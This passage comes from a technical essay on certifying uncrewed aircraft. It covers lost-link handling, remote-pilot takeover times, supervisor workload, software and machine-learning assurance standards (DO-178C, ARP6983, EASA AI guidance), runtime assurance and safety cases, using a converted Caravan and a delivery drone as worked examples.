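In either of the first two arrangements, losing the link temporarily turns the flight into the third. The software therefore needs much the same abilities in all three, but it needs them less often if a person is normally available. Suppose an emergency that calls for judgement occurs on one flight in 500, and the link fails on one in 1,000. If the two are independent, both happen on only one flight in 500,000. This is the best argument for keeping a remote pilot. The argument fails if one fault can cause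 both, as when an electrical failure disables the radio and half the instruments, so the certifier should look for shared causes first.

Some of the duties to divide up are implicit in design rules. The American airworthiness code for small aeroplanes, Part 23, mentions the pilot and flight crew in many requirements. sUAS News' *Pilot Requirements for Uncrewed Aircraft Covered in New ASTM White Paper* (2025) describes a method for finding the safety purpose of each one. For example, an aeroplane must be controllable without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. For an unmanned aircraft, it would be sensible to extend this requirement to the supervisor's screen.

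### A lost link from start to finish

Suppose the four-tonne Caravan is cruising at 90 m/s under a remote pilot when its link fails.

The aircraft and the ground station have to detect a lost link separately. Each checks for a regular signal from the other. Links can drop out briefly, for example when a wing blocks the antenna in a turn, so the designer has to choose how long a silence counts as a loss. With a threshold of 10 seconds, the Caravan covers 900 m before its software reacts. A much shorter threshold would start the procedure needlessly. The link can also fail in only one direction. If the aircraft's data still arrive but the pilot's commands don't get through, the screen looks normal until the pilot tries to change something.

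The aircraft then waits in case the link comes back, while the ground crew tries a backup. In a one-minute wait it flies another 5.4 km. Holding course and height is the obvious choice in cruise. But if a controller has cleared the aircraft to descend from 8,000 ft to 6,000 ft and the link fails at 7,000 ft, levelling off could put it in the way of traffic that the controller planned to send above it. The manufacturer has to decide beforehand what the aircraft will do in such cases. The detect and avoid system must also be able to manoeuvre the aircraft without the pilot from the first second, or the aircraft has no protection against collisions during the wait.

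If the link stays down, the aircraft follows a route that somebody loaded earlier. A model checker could verify something like this, where ∨ means "or":

□ ( B linkLost → ◇≤60 ( B linkRestored ∨ B onLostLinkRoute ) )

A proof could show that whenever the software registers a lost link, within 60 seconds it registers either that the link is back or that the aircraft is on its lost-link route. The proof wouldn't show that the route is suitable. The runway at the end may have closed since take-off, so the remote pilot has to keep the route up to date while the link works. The certifier should also check that the aircraft has enough fuel to fly the lost-link route from every point on the planned route.

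When an unmanned aircraft loses its control link, air traffic control needs to know that nobody is controlling it and what it will do next. In the United States, the aircraft can signal the lost link by switching its transponder to code 7400. The remote pilot has to explain what the aircraft will do, probably by telephone, because many systems relay the pilot's voice through the aircraft and lose the voice channel when the link fails. The controller can't give the aircraft instructions, but can move other traffic if told the aircraft's route, its heights and when it will turn. ICAO hasn't finished its procedures for the link, so a manufacturer can't yet rely on a complete international procedure for losing it.

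At the destination, a local radio may restore the link in time for the approach. Otherwise the aircraft must land itself, brake and shut down its engine, and the airport must keep other traffic off the runway until someone has towed the aircraft away. If the link comes back at 200 ft, automatically returning control would leave the landing to a pilot who may have seen nothing for half an hour. It would be safer for the software to continue until the pilot deliberately takes over.

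An accident in April 2006 shows how this sequence can go wrong. A US government Predator B flying along the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's console had locked up and that he had switched to a second one, where a lever was set to cut off fuel. The engine stopped. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, so he deliberately broke the link, expecting the aircraft to climb and follow its lost-link route. Without an engine, the aircraft couldn't climb, and it shut down equipment to save its battery, including the transponder that controllers relied on to track it.

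The lost-link procedure was designed for an aircraft with a working engine, and the person responsible for rescuing the flight had caused the emergency. A certifier should therefore test lost link together with other faults, including mistakes at the ground station.

### The time needed to take over

Even if the controls allow a pilot to intervene, a certifier can count on the intervention only if the emergency allows enough time for the pilot to notice the problem, understand it and act.

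In some emergencies, it is obvious whether the response should be automated or left to a human. A delivery drone that loses all lift at 100 m hits the ground in about four and a half seconds, so its parachute has to open automatically. If the destination closes an hour before arrival, almost any remote pilot has time to choose another.

Traffic conflicts fall in between. Suppose a remote pilot takes 5 seconds to notice an alert, 10 to understand it and 3 to choose a manoeuvre, and the link adds a 1-second delay, for a total of 19 seconds. DO-365 starts to count an alert as late 20 seconds before the aircraft loses well clear, so an alert at that point would leave only 1 second to complete the manoeuvre. If the pilot must first spend 45 seconds finishing another task, the total is 64 seconds, longer than even the 55 seconds' warning that DO-365 requires on average.

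The certifier needs to know about the slow responses, because the average can be 19 seconds even if one pilot in ten takes a minute. As with the scenario tests for software, 300 successes in a row would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of takeovers exceed the limit, but only if the trials resemble real work. A pilot who knows that a failure is coming in the next five minutes will respond faster than one in the fourth hour of an uneventful shift. If the 300 trials all use the same three pilots, they are also weak evidence of how other pilots would respond.

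Formal proof can't replace these measurements. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) modelled a pilot and a software copilot in an air taxi. When satellite navigation disagrees with two other position sensors, the software alerts the pilot, who accepts or rejects its diagnosis. The researchers proved safety properties of the whole team, assuming that both members meet their requirements, including that the pilot responds to the warning. They recognise that nobody can really place requirements on a human, and suggest checking in a simulator whether pilots behave as expected. They left late and missing pilot responses to future work.

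One of the proven properties is that the aircraft won't stop using a sensor it judges unreliable if the pilot disagrees. This keeps the pilot in charge, but the property would also hold if the pilot were wrong and the aircraft kept navigating by a faulty sensor.

### One person supervising several aircraft

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the "fan-out", and estimate it as

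fan-out = (time a machine can go without attention ÷ time it needs when it gets attention) + 1.

If each cargo aircraft needs three minutes of help every two hours, it goes 117 minutes without any, and the formula gives 117 ÷ 3 + 1 = 40 aircraft. This is far too many for safety, because the formula assumes that the aircraft take turns. If they need help at random, independent moments, the supervisor may be busy with one when another calls:

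| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of the supervisor's time needed | Chance that another aircraft already needs help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 20 | 50% | 38% |
| 28 | 70% | 50% |

A supervisor of ten aircraft could be idle three-quarters of the time and still be unavailable for one call in five. The caller would wait about a minute and a half on average, which is acceptable for a change of destination but too long in a traffic conflict. The true figures would be worse, because one thunderstorm can affect several aircraft at once and one failure at the ground station can cut every link.

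The 70% row matters because of an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16, and the researchers proposed 70% busy time as the point beyond which performance declines. They noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

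The number 16 doesn't apply to cargo aircraft, which need different kinds of help and have to avoid other traffic. The 70% threshold is more likely to apply, but it measures overload, and a supervisor well below it can still respond too late to an urgent call. A certifier should therefore rely on the supervisor only for problems that can wait, and ask for trials in which two or three aircraft need help at the same time.

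### EASA's study of airliners with one pilot at the controls

The most thorough recent work on removing a pilot concerns crewed airliners. Manufacturers had proposed that one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, and EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

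A pilot can be slow to take over. One simulation study suggested that a pilot takes 90 seconds on average to detect that the colleague in the next seat is incapacitated. Existing sensors detect incapacitation less accurately than a colleague does, especially when it is partial. According to the scientific literature, grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. In experiments, a pilot who had just woken was supposed to take no part in flying or decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to follow when something had gone wrong.

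A remote pilot on duty should be awake, so the 15- and 35-minute figures don't apply, but other findings probably do. The pilots flying alone reported boredom throughout, although their workload was comfortable. After an interruption, crews found it hard to work together again, partly because one pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. A supervisor who turns to an aircraft after an hour will have the same difficulty. One pilot, handling a cabin medical emergency alone, chose the wrong diversion airport, and nobody noticed the mistake until the second pilot returned.

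A lone remote pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes or notice if they have a stroke. This is easier to fix on the ground, where a colleague can sit in the same room and someone else can take over during a toilet break. An operator should show that it has made such arrangements before it claims that remote piloting is as safe as flying with a two-person crew.

The study isn't evidence that one pilot is unsafe. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting, and Rutten and colleagues often couldn't assess the systems meant to help the lone pilot because the manufacturers hadn't supplied details. Better cockpit systems might change the study's conclusion. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, it wants systems that include workload management and pilot health monitoring. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation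 Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to speed up the integration of automated flight deck technology.

### The dispute over removing the pilot

Circular 328, ICAO's 2011 guidance on unmanned aircraft, states that an unmanned aircraft sharing airspace or an aerodrome with other traffic must have a pilot responsible for it. ICAO did not expect technology to take over that responsibility in the foreseeable future. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, a paper from ICAO's secretariat, explains that civil aviation is based on the notion of a pilot directing the aircraft from inside it. However, a working paper from some participants in the ICAO Assembly describes companies planning flights with no human involvement, and mentions an opportunity in Canada for autonomous cargo deliveries run from a central control centre.

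IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the same Assembly that automation can make two pilots safer but can't compensate for leaving only one on the flight deck. It doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. Pilot unions have an interest in the jobs, but the EASA study supports their position on current evidence, though not the doubt that the risks could ever become tolerable.

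Airbus responded to the study by saying that "pilots will remain at the heart of operations", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. EASA said it did not foresee single-pilot airline flights within the next decade.

Most developers of unmanned air taxis and cargo aircraft propose to keep a human involved, but outside the aircraft. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is designing a four-seat air taxi that flies itself while "multi-vehicle supervisors" oversee every flight from the ground and can intervene. Reliable Robotics keeps a remote pilot for its Caravan. Elroy Air also used one in a demonstration with the FAA and the state of Louisiana. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted EVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) dates the demonstration to 31 August 2026. The hybrid-electric aircraft flew under a federal trial programme for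 new kinds of aircraft. A successful demonstration provides useful evidence about the aircraft and its link to the pilot, but it can't show how the system would perform without the remote pilot, or with one pilot shared among ten aircraft.

### Flight coordinators without a pilot certificate

The FAA's Part 108 proposal goes further for drones at low altitude. Each operator would have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and staff training, and flight coordinators, who would oversee flights and intervene if necessary. None of them would need a pilot certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once. Operators would have to report any loss of control or communication. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* predicts that one person will oversee a whole fleet in some highly automated operations,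 but only one drone at a time in others.

The FAA reasons that a pilot's traditional responsibilities assume someone at the controls, whereas a coordinator would mostly give high-level commands to automated systems. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) explains that the agency also matches the rigour of its requirements to the public's exposure to risk, which is low when an aircraft is small and carries nobody. The FAA had already dropped the practical flying test for Part 107 pilots, because drone designs varied too much for a uniform test and there weren't enough examiners.

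TTD's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025), a submission from a federation of American transport unions, argues that many of the pilot's responsibilities stay with the person on the ground. The federation wants that person to have training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's. It objects to the proposed minimum of five hours' supervised experience, which need not come from real operations. It compares this with the minimum for airline and charter pilots, which is 25 hours on revenue flights.

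The Pilot Institute, a training company, compares coordinators to aircraft dispatchers, who plan and monitor airline flights from the ground. Dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training (DroneXL, 2025). The institute wants coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights, and to pass an FAA written exam. It would benefit because it sells such training, but it is right that without a common test, an operator could train its coordinators badly without outsiders knowing.

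Another objection comes from drone operators who want to keep flying by hand. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises their complaint that simplified controls would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground operations that rely on skilled pilots. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a separate pathway for low-risk flights, each under a certificated remote pilot who steers the drone or gives it a simple programmed route.

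Neither side has shown that its preferred person would intervene in time. A pilot certificate shows that someone knows the rules and, in crewed aviation, can fly, but it doesn't measure how quickly that person can understand what one drone among 20 is doing after an uneventful morning. The FAA's position is reasonable for an operation that would meet its safety target even if the coordinator did nothing. If the operator's evidence of safety depends on the coordinator preventing accidents, the FAA should ask for takeover times measured on that operator's own screens, with its own staff and the largest number of drones one coordinator will oversee.

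## Applying the standards for software and machine learning

Software has to perform whatever duties the person on the ground gives up. An authority will ask how the manufacturer developed that software as well as how it behaves, because no affordable number of test flights could show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. The development standards rely on a specification of what the program should do. Applying them is a good way to find where the program departs from that specification, but it is much less effective when the specification omits something or when a neural network has learned its behaviour from examples.

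### From a hazard to an assurance level

Engineers start with two standards from SAE International, an engineering body. ARP4761 describes how to analyse hazards, and ARP4754 how to turn the results into requirements for each system. Engineers list the ways a function could fail and classify each failure by the severity of its worst effect. This classification determines the permitted failure rate and the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how much work the developers must do to find mistakes. For software, DO-178C sets out that work as a list of objectives.

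| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted about once in | Level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Engineers can estimate a failure rate for parts that break at random, such as circuit boards, but they can't count undiscovered software mistakes. The software level therefore sets how much effort developers must make, rather than a failure rate they must meet. Level A software should contain fewer mistakes than level C software, but the level doesn't measure how many remain.

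### Choosing an emergency landing site

Suppose the four-tonne Caravan loses its only engine while its radio link is down, and a program must choose where to land. The program could choose a bad site, choose too late, or choose none at all. At other times, it could begin an emergency landing when the engine is running normally.

The manufacturer and the authority first have to agree on what "catastrophic" means with nobody on board. If it means a death on the ground, choosing a bad site is catastrophic and may happen only once in a billion hours. But the choice matters only after the engine has stopped. If that happens once in 100,000 hours, the program may choose a fatal site in one engine failure out of 10,000:

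10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The engineers then divide this allowance among the camera, the map, the program and the autopilot. If the shares are equal, each may cause one fatal landing in 40,000. The Navy's helicopter trials had no unsafe decisions in 79 landings, which is enough to support a claim of only about one unsafe decision in 26 landings.

The assurance level is more open to argument. ARP4754 allows a lower level for part of a system when a catastrophe requires two independent failures, so one part might be at level A and the other at level C. The manufacturer could argue that level C is enough for the program that chooses the landing site because the engine has to fail first. This argument fails if the same program also decides when to begin an emergency landing, because a single error could then make a working aircraft land at an unsafe site. A separate, simple level A program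 that checks the engine sensors would solve that problem. The authority might still insist on level A for the choice of site, since engines do fail, and the program would then be the only protection for people on the ground.

American guidance for small aeroplanes is more lenient. It would normally allow a single-engined turboprop of this weight one catastrophic failure in 100 million hours, with software at level B. But it was written for aeroplanes with pilots, so a manufacturer shouldn't count on the same terms. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives non-binding advice on parts of the current edition of ARP4754 that may need explaining.

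### What DO-178C, DO-254 and DO-333 require

DO-178C requires the developers to break each requirement down until a programmer can write it as code. For the landing program, one chain might look like this:

1. The system must choose a site that the aircraft can reach.
2. The software must reject any site further away than 90% of the gliding distance.
3. A formula gives the gliding distance from height, wind and speed.
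4. A line of code compares the two distances.
5. Tests place sites at 89%, 90% and 91% of the gliding distance.

At level A, the developers must be able to follow this chain in both directions, so that they can find any requirement that has no code and any code that has no requirement and might do something nobody asked for.

They must also show that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose the program accepts a site if it is reachable, long enough and clear. At level C, every statement has to run at least once, which takes one test with a good site. At level B, the decision must come out both ways, which takes two tests. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes four tests, one with a good site and three with sites that each fail only one condition, a different one each time.

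DO-254 applies the same levels to electronic hardware, mainly chips whose logic the manufacturer designs. If a chip drops some of the camera's images, even software that works correctly will choose based on incomplete data.

DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C that allows formal proof to replace some reviews and tests. The manufacturer might prove, for example, that the program never chooses a site it has labelled as occupied when an unoccupied one is available. Tests can cover only some combinations of sites, but the proof covers them all. To get credit for it, the manufacturer must:

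- use a sound method, meaning one that never reports a property as true when it may be false
- show that the formula means the same as the requirement
- justify every assumption
- show that the proof tool is reliable enough for the job
- still run tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about the program may not cover the compiler or the processor.

The proofs about the Liverpool group's Executive would be useful evidence under DO-333, but the manufacturer would also have to support the proofs' assumptions and assure the software that runs the Executive's plans.

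The 20 kg delivery drone may not need all this. In July 2026, EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, opened a consultation on a lighter framework. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) describes the framework as setting minimum software processes for systems in EASA's specific category, without prescribing detailed development methods.

### When the requirements omit a duty

The landing program could meet all 71 objectives and still steer the Caravan towards children. If its requirements specify landing on the largest flat, open area within gliding distance, it may choose a school playing field on a weekday afternoon, when children are using it.

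DO-178C starts from the system's requirements. ARP4754 requires the manufacturer to check that these are correct and complete, but if no reviewer thinks of schools, the review won't reveal that a requirement about them is missing. Fisher and colleagues add that most existing standards cover autonomy and uncertainty little, if at all, although autonomy is most needed and most dangerous in uncertain situations.

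An assumption about the pilot can also distort the hazard analysis, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down using data from a single sensor. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed the crew would recognise the problem and counter it in time. In 2018 and 2019, two crews could not, and 346 people died. Better checking of the code against its requirements would not have helped much, because the software was mostly doing what Boeing had specified.

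The same thing could happen to a converted Caravan. Its original hazard analysis assumes a pilot on board, so a manufacturer who reuses that analysis may use severity ratings that are too low. The certifier should ask for a list of every failure whose classification depends on a pilot noticing or correcting it.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues worked on requirements for a software copilot that proposes another place to land when a damaged vehicle blocks an air taxi's landing pad. The copilot explains its reasoning, and the pilot accepts the proposal or asks for alternatives. They took requirements from the training that teaches airline crews to work together. One is that the copilot must wait for an acknowledgement, to confirm that the pilot has received the information. Their method can also check whether the requirements for one component contradict each other.

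This is a good way to find conflicts, but the proof about the copilot leaves out much of the landing decision. A separate program identified nearby airports and calculated routes over less populated areas, so a manufacturer would have to assure that program too.

### Why learned functions do not fit

The landing program needs to interpret camera images to tell an empty field from an occupied one. Nobody knows how to write rules that do this well, so a manufacturer would probably train a neural network on many thousands of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs mostly match the labels.

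If the network mistakes a crowd under umbrellas for a row of hay bales, the cause may be that the training pictures contained no crowds in the rain. There is no faulty line of code to correct. The developers can add such pictures and retrain the network, but this changes weights throughout the network, so it may start to make mistakes on pictures it used to get right.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* which parts of the usual process stop working. The intended behaviour comes partly from the data, so written requirements don't fully describe it. Engineers can't link an individual weight to a requirement. Test coverage loses its value because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single picture can achieve 100% coverage. Developers also train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to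 run on smaller ones in the aircraft, which can subtly change the results.

Unpredictability is a less serious objection, because a trained network with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same picture every time. However, nobody can use its answers to 10,000 pictures to predict its answer to a new one unless those pictures represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

The main response is "learning assurance", which adds evidence about the data and the training to the usual software evidence. For the landing network, the manufacturer would first define the conditions in which the network may be used, such as height, season, light and terrain. It would then show that the pictures cover those conditions and are correctly labelled, test the network on pictures kept out of training, and estimate how much worse it might do on new ones. Finally, it would check that the version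 in the aircraft behaves like the one it tested. Engineers call this process W-shaped because it adds a second V to the traditional V-shaped process, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing.

Learning assurance makes the image set part of the specification, so the set, like written requirements, can leave out conditions that matter. If nobody thinks of crowds in the rain, they will be missing from both the training and test images, and the network can score very well without being tested on them.

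### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels by its relationship to the human user. The landing function could be at any of them:

| Level | What the AI does | Example | EASA's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts terrain pictures for later study | Outside the first proposed rules |
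| 1 | Assists a person who decides | Marks possible fields on the remote pilot's screen | Guidance and proposed rules |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Steers to a field unless the remote pilot overrides it | Guidance and proposed rules |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Chooses a field after the link has failed | Draft guidance only |

EASA has therefore left autonomous AI out of its first proposed rules, but still plans to address it. On 3 June 2026, EASA published draft guidance for level 3 as the third issue of its AI concept paper. Level 3 includes operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The draft also adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

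*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA counts a system as symbolic AI if it draws its own conclusions from a store of knowledge, but not if it is a traditional program whose rules were all written into the code by people and can be traced. This distinction matters for the Liverpool group's program because an aircraft that follows hand-written plans might come under DO-178C alone, while one that reasons its way to new plans would need the additional evidence for AI.

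The proposed rules are at an earlier stage than the guidance. EASA published them in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, which sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with other techniques to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list unmanned aircraft manufacturers among those affected.

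A manufacturer doesn't have to wait for the rules to be final, because EASA can impose special conditions on an individual project. It did so in 2022 after receiving a proposal to put a neural network in a small aeroplane. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper, because the existing code did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. The concept paper covered only level 1. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially refuse machine learning in components at DAL A or B. The first approvals expected were for modest functions, which Dubois lists in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* as runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection.

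The exclusion of levels A and B is a bigger obstacle for the Caravan's landing network than the exclusion of level 3 from the proposed rules. A special condition could adapt the draft guidance to an aircraft with nobody in control, but the network would still be ineligible if the hazard analysis put it at level A.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including data quality, record-keeping, robustness and human oversight. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the main EU aviation law so that rule-makers must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's proposed rules are the first step toward doing so. A manufacturer will therefore mostly deal with EASA and should not need separate approval under the Act.

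Human oversight will be the hardest requirement to reconcile with autonomous flight. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft suggests that at level 3, either a remote person could intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent system could do the monitoring in place of a human.

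The first arrangement fits Article 14 reasonably well while the link works. The second is hard to describe as oversight by a person, although it might make the aircraft safer. EASA has some freedom because aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account but need not copy them. Nobody has settled whether that freedom legally extends to replacing the human overseer with software.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

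American and European authorities both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer can use much the same software evidence for both. SAE and EUROCAE formed a committee in 2019 that is trying to produce a similarly shared standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

The new standard's main idea is the "machine learning constituent", which groups one or more trained models with the software that prepares their inputs and outputs. For the landing function, the constituent might include the network, the program that crops the camera images, and the program that turns the network's scores into labels. ARP4754 would still apply to the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C and DO-254 to the finished software and hardware. The new standard covers the work between those two stages, from choosing data to verifying the model.

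SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition of the standard deliberately limited to supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and to functions that the hazard analysis places at DAL C or lower. The standard covers unmanned aircraft but leaves out human factors and information security. A second edition is to add more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

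The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA thought the standard focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants direct evidence of matters such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how well the data cover the valid inputs.

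The FAA has a point, because a careful development process can still produce a poor network, and the safety of people on the ground depends on where the Caravan lands. But evidence about the finished network comes mostly from test pictures, and the certifier can judge those only by knowing how the developers collected them. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence about both the process and the finished network.

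### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles instead of detailed rules. Applicants should use existing processes where they work, start with functions that have little effect on safety, and keep accountability with the people who design the system. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. Only learned AI is eligible for the first approvals. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the FAA's roadmap gives no dates, whereas EASA's expected fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

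The FAA settles new questions through "issue papers", which record what it and an applicant have agreed for one project. Collins Aerospace used one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method of showing compliance.

This proves that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it was an easy case. The function was at DAL D, and the pilot could ignore its advice. At that level, DO-178C doesn't require developers to trace source code to requirements or measure how much of the code their tests exercise, so the worst problems with neural networks hardly arose. A certifier can learn little from the approval about a network that chooses where an aircraft comes down.

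Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, fear that companies will have to certify the same system twice if the two regulators don't converge. They have a commercial interest in avoiding this, but duplicated work would also take up the time of scarce machine learning specialists at both agencies.

The FAA regards drones and cargo flights as good ways to gain experience with AI because the risks are lower. This makes sense for the 20 kg drone. The four-tonne Caravan also carries only cargo, but it can kill people on the ground, so the absence of passengers is a poor reason to require less assurance.

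### Attempts to go beyond level C

American research reports show how unsettled the higher levels are. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A month later, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applied a different approach, "Overarching Properties", to a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with a runway.

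Overarching Properties replace a long list of objectives with three claims: that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system does what the specification says, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The first claim makes the missing-duty problem easy to see. For the landing program, the manufacturer would have to argue that landing in the "largest flat, open area" is what people need, and a reviewer would have good reason to ask about schools.

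A more concrete method works when engineers already know the right answer for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests it on simplified versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. The raw ACAS X tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the tables in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

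The researchers run the network on every combination of inputs in the table and store the correct answer in a smaller table wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there, and this combination reproduced every entry in the original table. The best networks alone matched at least 97% of the entries. Together with the stored corrections, they were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turns, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

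This method compresses the table well, but it guarantees the right answer only for the combinations in the table. Most real encounters fall between those combinations, so a manufacturer must also show how the system behaves there. An earlier version of the method checked continuous ranges of inputs, but only for part of the problem. The simplified turning system also fixed the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft per second, and the tables for the full system could be up to 10,000 times larger.

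The method also copies any mistake in the original table. Jeannin and colleagues found advice in a development version of ACAS X that could lead to a near collision, and a perfect copy would give the same advice. The method can't be used for the Caravan's landing network, because nobody has a table of the right answer for every possible view of the ground.

### Runtime assurance

A manufacturer may be able to avoid certifying a complex function to the highest level by limiting what it can do. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor watches the aircraft and takes control away from the complex function before it leaves its safe limits. ASTM's F3269, first published in 2017, describes the arrangement. It has four main parts:

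- the complex function, which may be a neural network
- a monitor that checks a few measurable limits
- a recovery function that performs a simple, safe action
- a switch between the complex function and the recovery function.

The monitor, recovery function and switch need the assurance level that the hazard requires. The complex function can have a lower level, provided its errors can't also disable the other three.

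Suppose the delivery drone can hover, and a neural network chooses its path to save battery power in the wind. The monitor has to keep it inside a geofence. If the drone flies towards the boundary at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate a, and its position may be wrong by e, the monitor must take over at a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a + e.

At 30 m/s, with a one-second reaction, braking at 5 m/s² and a position error of 10 m, the drone needs 30 + 90 + 10 = 130 m to stop inside the boundary. At 15 m/s it needs 47.5 m. Engineers can assure this calculation with DO-178C, or prove it correct, without understanding how the network chooses its path. Even if the network were badly wrong, the drone would still stop inside the boundary as long as the monitor, brakes and position data worked.

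The F-16 fighter has a similar system that takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react. The system rolls the wings level and pulls up. This works because nearly the same manoeuvre is right every time.

A forced landing has no such manoeuvre. The monitor could reject the network's chosen field if the map shows it is too short or out of gliding range. If the network chose a dangerous field in one engine failure out of 100, and the monitor missed one in 100 of those, the combined rate would be one in 10,000, which is the target in the earlier example. But the two must fail independently, and an outdated map could cause both to fail. The monitor also can't check the field for people unless it has its own way of detecting them, which may require another neural network.

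Even if a monitor correctly rejects the field, the aircraft still needs somewhere else to land. The best remedy is for the manufacturer to survey landing sites along the route before the flight and have the monitor divert the aircraft whenever it is about to leave glide range of all of them. If the Caravan glides ten metres for every metre of height and keeps 1,000 ft in reserve for lining up, it can glide about 21 km from 8,000 ft above the ground. Suitable sites every 40 km along a straight route would then be enough in still air.

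Just after take-off, at 1,500 ft, the same aircraft can reach only sites within about 1.5 km, and many airports have none that close. There may also be people in a surveyed field when the aircraft needs to land. In those cases the monitor has no known safe action to choose, and the manufacturer must still show that the landing program itself makes good decisions.

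## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A certifier may have sound proofs, simulation results, flight-test reports and takeover times for an aircraft and still not know whether it is safe enough. A safety case is the argument that connects this evidence. It starts from one claim about a stated use of the aircraft, splits it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

### The top claim for an unmanned Caravan

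Suppose an operator wants to fly four-tonne Caravans between regional airports under instrument rules, with one remote pilot for each aircraft. The top claim could be:

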